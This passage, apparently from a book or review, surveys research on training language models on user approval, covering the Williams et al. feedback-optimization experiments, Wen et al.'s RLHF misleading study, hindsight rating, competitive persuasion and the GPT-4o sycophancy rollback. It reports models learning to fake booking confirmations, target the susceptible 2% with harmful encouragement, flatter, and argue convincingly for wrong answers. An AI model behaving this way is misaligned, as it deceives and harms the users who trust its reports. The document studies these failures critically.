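Ibrahim and colleagues followed this benefit over three weeks, during which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant or had no assigned assistant. Those with the affirming assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than those with the neutral one. However, they did not feel more understood by other people or become more open to being wrong. They reported being slightly less satisfied with their social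 lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they spent about as much time with others.

Talking to AI can also change where people turn for support. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (participants could select both). Neither share changed much among people assigned impersonal topics. Participants whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end, although the study did not vary validation directly.

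These are stated preferences, and whether such a shift is a loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Talking to an assistant may help someone who has nobody to call, but a person who would have called a friend misses the chance to hear from someone who may know the other side of the story. Ratings may not show this difference, because both people might rate the conversation the same.

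## Language models trained on approval and on being picked

If people give agreeable replies higher ratings, training on their ratings should make a model more agreeable. Several research teams have made approval or selection the reward to see how far this goes and what else a model learns. They all used simulated users or reward models rather than people as judges during training, and some then tested the trained models on people.

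### Learning from simulated users

Companies usually pay annotators to judge their models' replies, but ratings from users, such as a thumbs up, are free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn from these ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas RLHF normally needs people to compare two replies to the same message.

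The training ran in cycles. In each cycle, the current model talked with simulated users, which were language models following written instructions about what to like. The program picked out the conversations these users had rated especially high or low. Training then made the model more likely to reply as it had in the high-rated conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the low-rated ones. The cycles continued until satisfaction stopped rising. The researchers generated 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

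| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
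| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few cycles and grew more extreme as training continued.

Booking gives the clearest example of performed warmth. Users couldn't see the assistant's failed attempts to use the tool, so a false confirmation pleased them as much as a real one. Sometimes the assistant instead asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which also avoided mentioning the error.

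The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems, and they wrote the instructions that led users to favor harmful replies. They call the advice setting unrealistic because its users always enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the assistant more highly. The model unsurprisingly learned to do what earned good ratings. The speed with which its earlier safety training failed is more informative.

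### Singling out the 2%

In real life, many people who ask for help with a drug problem would give a low rating to an assistant that told them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. One kind rated harmful encouragement highly and had background descriptions that made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other kind rated sound advice highly and seemed independent from their descriptions.

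Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. According to Williams and colleagues, this also happened when those users weren't described as gullible.

Invented numbers can show why training would produce such a split. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement. Among the 2% of users who are susceptible, 20% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement.

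| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average approval, but only 1.4 percentage points more than giving everyone sound advice. A developer watching the average would therefore see a small improvement and no sign of the harm behind it.

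Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. The benchmark questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies. Filtering the training data and adding more safety training did not reliably solve the problem.

The team also looked for signs that a model was manipulating people on purpose. They had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and in rare cases it included an explicitly harmful aim. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. They draw no firm conclusion about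 intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

### Would real people reward this?

These results depend on simulated users, who may be easier to please than people. Simulated users don't live with the consequences of a model's answers, such as arriving at the airport without a ticket or relapsing into drug use. They were general-purpose language models given written instructions, whereas the simulated voters in Democratic AI learned from records of real people's play. The experiments can therefore show what a model learns from a given pattern of ratings, but not how common that pattern is among people.

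Williams and colleagues reply that the pattern doesn't need to be common. If 2% of users are enough, only a few people need to reward harmful encouragement, and it is hard to believe that nobody would. The reply is convincing for emotional support, where a user may want permission more than advice. It is less convincing for bookings, because most travellers would eventually discover a false confirmation, and a developer who collected ratings after the trip would get a very different signal.

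The simulation may also have made susceptible users unusually easy to identify. Thousands of them responded in the same way, and their descriptions usually showed that they were susceptible. Real people's vulnerabilities differ, and the same person may welcome flattery one day and resent it the next. But a real assistant may know much more about its users than a short description contains, especially if it remembers earlier conversations.

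The team considered an experiment with real users too expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They also tested other models and found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024, and their exact rates of bad behaviour are a poor guide to those of the larger systems that have replaced them.

### Human evaluators who became more convinced

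Another experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used real people to test the effects of training. It compared models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers, which made it possible to check whether a model had become more correct or only more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models, one built from judgements of such arguments and the other from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. In the programming task, the model wrote code to solve a problem.

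The programming reward imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the code. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

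| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of its reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

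The reading models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

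Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the training program had cut the reading passages short. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but the model received fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86 to 88% of the questions had become impossible to answer.

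The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so they couldn't check which answer was right. If the model being trained couldn't find the right answer either, training could improve little except how persuasively it wrote. In the rerun, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

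Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the model and its judge the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on full access to the passage.

The original team defended the restricted view as realistic, since human judges often lack the time or information to check an answer. That is sometimes true, as it was for their own evaluators, who had three minutes with a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. But a developer can usually give a reward model the whole passage, and one who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide it.

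The reinvestigation covered only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Shortened inputs also affected roughly a third of the programming problems, but nobody has shown how much they contributed to the programming result. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the dispute is about how often normal training would produce a model that misleads people this way. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish paid annotators from users, whose ratings have caused such problems in released products.

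### Rating a conversation after its consequences

A rater who can't check an answer might still be able to judge its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the consequences are known, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The method simulates the consequences because waiting for real ones can be slow, and letting people suffer them for the sake of training can be unethical.

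In their main example, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. It can see a full list of features and prices, while the customer has to ask. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant answers a simulated customer's questions.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. Another model, which the researchers call a world model, works out what happens next, such as whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they needed.
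4. The customer compares two such experiences and says which assistant served them better.
5. Training makes the preferred assistant's replies more likely.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can influence that guess. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. If the assistant persuades the customer that there is a 95% chance that a television is suitable, its expected value to them is

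0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

An honest assistant that says no television in the shop is suitable leaves the customer with 0, so the false claim looks better at the time of the rating. If the real chance that the television is suitable is only 10%, the expected value of the purchase is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80, and the honest assistant does better once the customer knows the outcome. The false claim can affect what the customer buys, but not whether the television is suitable. To keep the customer's choice separate from the television's suitability, the developer doesn't show the assistant's conversation to the world model.

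In simulation, ordinary training raised customers' immediate satisfaction while their actual benefit fell below zero, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Training with hindsight raised both. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. The researchers measured actual benefit much as in the example, except that a suitable product scored less than 1 if a cheaper one would also have been suitable.

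| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants until they found out what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served people better. Immediate satisfaction with that assistant was related to how much people benefited, but immediate satisfaction with the other was not.

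This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, but the shopping task suits the method unusually well. Each product either met the customer's requirement or didn't, and the program had data on which did. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read answers that the models had generated in advance, so they couldn't question an assistant further about a doubtful claim.

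In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would probably have kept its rating. A fairer version of the study would tell these people what they had missed, much as selectors in the trust game saw what the rejected candidate would have returned.

For advice about a quarrel, the world model would have to predict how another person will react. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort these predictions, since its replies don't affect them. But if the world model is too optimistic about what happens when people refuse to apologise, training with hindsight will favour assistants that advise against apologising. The researchers accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations. Training with hindsight also doesn't take into account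 what other people affected by the advice think of it.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A seller usually cares more about whether a customer prefers its message to a competitor's than about whether the customer likes it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win such contests. The title refers to competition that pushes everyone to act in ways that leave them collectively worse off.

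The study had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who each commented on both versions and picked one.

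El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular version and trained the model to produce the winner and the reasoning that led to it. In their own method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. An audience member might explain in a comment which part of a pitch was appealing, whereas a vote applies to the whole pitch.

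The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task, where winning 50% of the choices meant a tie. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original material for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model and method | Choices won by trained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
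| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
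| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in 10 of the 12 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Campaign statements also contained more populist rhetoric, and social media posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

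The paper's summary makes the trade-off between sales and deception look worse than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Some repeated checks of the untrained model differed by more than that. The audience had to pick one of two pitches, so the 6.3% isn't an increase in purchases.

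The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false content rose from about 17 to 49. Even if every additional false post had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, Qwen would have gained only about 1.6 percentage points, but it gained 7.5. The models must therefore have won mainly in other ways, and El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own.

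Misrepresentation therefore looks more like a side effect of the training than a requirement for winning. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often but were chosen hardly any more often, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. A small rise in falsehoods could still matter to a company that publishes millions of messages.

### How far simulated audiences resemble people

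El and Zou checked one of their results with human judges, who preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, nearly the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%. This partly answers the objection to simulated choosers, because a model trained to please a simulated audience became more appealing to a real one. But the judges saw only the pitches and never received a product, so they had little chance to object to a false claim.

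The side effects of training also changed with the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by a personal background. The trained models were again chosen more often, and misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% relative to the untrained models. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Predicting the side effects of training for a real audience would require knowing a good deal about it.

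El and Zou point out that real users may know things that a simulated audience doesn't and may punish invented details. How often they do would depend on the task. Someone who buys a silicone watch case can feel whether it is silicone and return it if it isn't, so a seller could train on sales minus returns and get something close to a hindsight rating. A reader has no similar reason to check whether 78 or 80 people died, and will probably never find out.

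Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with the much larger models of 2026. A stronger model could write more convincing falsehoods and identify susceptible users from fainter cues. But it would also more often have a correct answer or a good product to recommend, which would make honesty a better way to win approval from anyone who can check.

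## GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick: released products tuned to user approval

The researchers who trained models on simulated users decided in advance what those users would reward. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using a training reward based partly on real users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In the same month, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes, but released a different version to the public.

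### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly and called them geniuses. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

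By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", which comes close to a definition of performed warmth. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

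According to the second account, the reinforcement learning behind such updates uses several reward signals. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April update combined fresher data with changes to memory and the use of feedback, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

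### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release, and most of the results were favourable.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
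| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the checks OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. The company's safety evaluations focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice has not improved. Testing on new users guards against chance results, but those users may like flattery for the same reasons as the users whose ratings trained the model.

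OpenAI says it had to choose between the favourable measurements and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the model because users who had tried it responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, the update was one of several candidates and was called HH internally. Users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The product team had come to treat the daily return rate as an important measure, so partner choice helped decide which model OpenAI released.

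OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but employees had apparently identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

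### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI established that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, but it was much less certain how. In an early assessment, it said that each change in the update "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

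An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The model learns from

total reward = primary score + w × user rating

where w is the weight given to users' ratings. With w at 0.5, the honest reply earns 1.25 and the flattering one 1.15, so honesty still wins. Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its praise to each person, raising the flattering reply's rating to 1.2. Without the new reward, this has no effect on training, because w is zero. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply earns 1.30 and beats the honest one. A test of either change alone would have missed this.

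OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes a comparison of the same update trained with and without the new reward.

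The thumbs ratings may not have been the whole cause, because the version OpenAI restored was reportedly sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that included the restored version, a late-March release known internally as GG, which OpenAI kept because it was better at maths, science and coding. If the new reward first appeared in April, it can't explain sycophancy in March, though it may have made an existing tendency worse.

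Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in a comment collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI's defence is that user ratings are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is convincing when a program fails to run, but a user who has just learned that their business plan is hopeless may also press thumbs-down, and both ratings count the same in the reward.

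### Changes to launch tests

OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good, as in the April decision. Its safety review would formally consider hallucination (invented information), deception, reliability and personality.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain even small updates to users. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. They might catch a problem that the experts missed, but if OpenAI mainly asked them whether they liked the model, it could repeat the mistake it made with the A/B test.

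In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback. Like the delayed ratings discussed earlier, this could expose poor advice but would miss harm to other people. Users who have become dependent on the model may also remain satisfied. The company also planned to offer several default personalities and seek "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave.

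OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later changes in the same direction. In June 2025, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring detected more flagged content. In October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite users to continue a conversation whether or not they need to.

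OpenAI was still adjusting its product to user preferences in January 2026. That month it shortened the default time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning before answering, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It said it was looking for the best balance between speed and quality, but users can notice a delay much more easily than a slightly less careful answer.

The release notes describe changes in tone up to May 2026 but give no sycophancy scores, so they don't show how much sycophancy has decreased. Two independent studies discussed earlier found that GPT-5.4-mini and ChatGPT-5.5 still agreed with people a good deal, but neither tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, so they can't show how much has improved since then.

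### GPT-5, and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Many users disliked it. *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports complaints that GPT-5 was slower, gave shorter and less engaging answers, and had lower message limits, even for paying customers. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) says OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because of the backlash against GPT-5's colder manner.

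OpenAI had also given people no time to adjust, removing the older models from consumer accounts as soon as GPT-5 arrived (Willison, 2025). By 12 August, GPT-4o was back for all paying users. In a post reproduced by NE Herald (2025), Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

After OpenAI withdrew the April update, these users spent months with the restored version and its successors, which were less extreme but still known for pleasing people, so they were not asking for the withdrawn update to return. Users complained about blatant flattery in April and about a cooler manner in August, but neither protest shows what most users wanted, because both came from people who cared enough to speak up.

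OpenAI still faced pressure to make its model more appealing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition was more intense than ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", and later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

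OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to outside developers. It said users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users.

The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was with those who could choose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If 5% of daily users were paying, 0.1% of all daily users would be 2% of those with access. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o in place of the default, and some may have switched because newer models had become warm enough for them.

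### What the attachment shows

Users' attachment to GPT-4o can be read as good evidence that it helped them. They had used the model for a long time, had tried its replacement, and in many cases paid for access, so their choice was better informed than that of a rater who compares two replies for a minute. Subscribers told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and also that they needed more time to move creative work to another model. A writer who has learned to get useful ideas from one model loses practical help when that model is withdrawn.

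Comfort can also be a benefit in itself, and a company that removes it because it thinks users shouldn't want it overrides their judgement about their own lives. One user quoted by Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". An outsider may find this troubling, but the quote doesn't show whether the relationship left the user better or worse off.

The attachment may instead have come from the same qualities that make sycophancy attractive. People may find it hard to give up a model that always takes their side, even if it improves nothing else in their lives, and those who rely on it will protest strongly when it is withdrawn. The strength of a protest would then partly reflect dependence. In Hunt's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman expects that billions of people may soon talk to an AI in this way, and says the prospect makes him uneasy although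 it "could be great".

Some evidence supports this second reading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users mentioned earlier, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If use were a good measure of benefit, one would expect the opposite. But lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use could be a result of their problems instead of a cause.

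Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues. GPT-5, which some users experienced as cold, was therefore safer in at least one respect, though a healthy user would rarely have reason to notice. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but without a comparison group they can't show how often a model's manner caused it.

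Attachment was not limited to GPT-4o. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

The two readings probably describe different people, and sometimes the same person at different times. Choosing GPT-4o over GPT-5 is fairly strong evidence that someone found it more useful or more pleasant in ways they could notice, but weak evidence that they were better off than if they had used chatbots less, because that wasn't one of the options. OpenAI could have learned more by first withdrawing GPT-4o from a random group of subscribers, then comparing their work, mood and friendships with other subscribers' some months later.

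### A leaderboard entry tuned for votes

An organisation now called LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous replies from language models. The site uses a Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into Elo scores, which it uses to rank the models. The votes also serve as preference data. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and ten points to just over 51%.

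When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. Testers then noticed that the model listed there was not the one Meta had released. The launch announcement, quoted by Willison, did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the tested version also carried a label saying Meta had optimised it for conversation. A reader could have discovered the difference, but might easily have assumed the score applied to the released model.

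The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. The variant's replies were consistently longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons. After a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the variant fell from second to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that a small difference in score can mean a difference of many places, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in votes.

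The adjustment suggests that the variant's position was partly due to presentation, but it still ranked near the top afterwards. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from better answers, and some from agreement or praise, which adjusting for length and formatting would mostly not remove.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added the released version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to early problems in how various services ran the models. Neither point explains why Meta submitted a different version for voting.

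Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was more critical in a January 2026 Financial Times interview. The Decoder reports that he said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start his own company and spoke harshly about Meta's AI operation in general, but this part of his account fits what was already public.

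### Selecting a model by votes

Meta had also used the leaderboard to compare private versions of its models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 of them on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the launch. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

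The inflation can come from luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena objects that this kind of luck disappears as new users vote. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena adds that the much larger gains shown by Singh and colleagues came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and that any developer may test several variants.

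Fresh votes are a good answer to the problem of luck, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters. If one variant wins because it writes longer replies with more emoticons, it will keep winning. LMArena says that any sizeable increase in score must come from "substantial model improvements", which assumes that a more popular model is a better one. Picking the most popular of 27 variants is a simple form of choice-based training, even if no algorithm uses the votes as a reward.

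Developers can also train on the votes directly. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment shows that a model can learn what this kind of contest rewards, but not whether it became more useful elsewhere.

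By September 2025, the rules in LMArena (2025) allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard. If a developer tests a model before release, its score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. This prevents a company from advertising the rank of a model nobody can use. Developers may still test several unreleased variants and receive data from those conversations, so they can continue to tune models to voters' tastes before releasing them.

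### What neither case can isolate

OpenAI gave the flattering model to its users, who could notice the flattery and complain. Meta, by contrast, gave the public a version that voters ranked much lower, so the people most likely to be misled were those who chose Maverick for its leaderboard rank. Like the friendly message in the coin game, the rank raised their expectations of a partner before they had seen how it behaved.

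Neither case isolates a single cause. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o at once and published no version of the update that differed only in the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta has not published how it trained the experimental Maverick, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of a more conversational style from other differences between the two versions. For stronger evidence about warmth itself, researchers need to train copies of the same model that differ only in manner and test whether their answers remain accurate.

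## Fine-tuning language models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher compared each of five language models with a copy they had trained to sound warmer. The warm copies gave more wrong answers and agreed more often with users' mistakes. The training did not reward them for being chosen or liked, so the study can show what a warm manner does without a reward for approval.

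### Making the training replies warmer

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sorted the conversations by type of request, such as factual, creative or technical, and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

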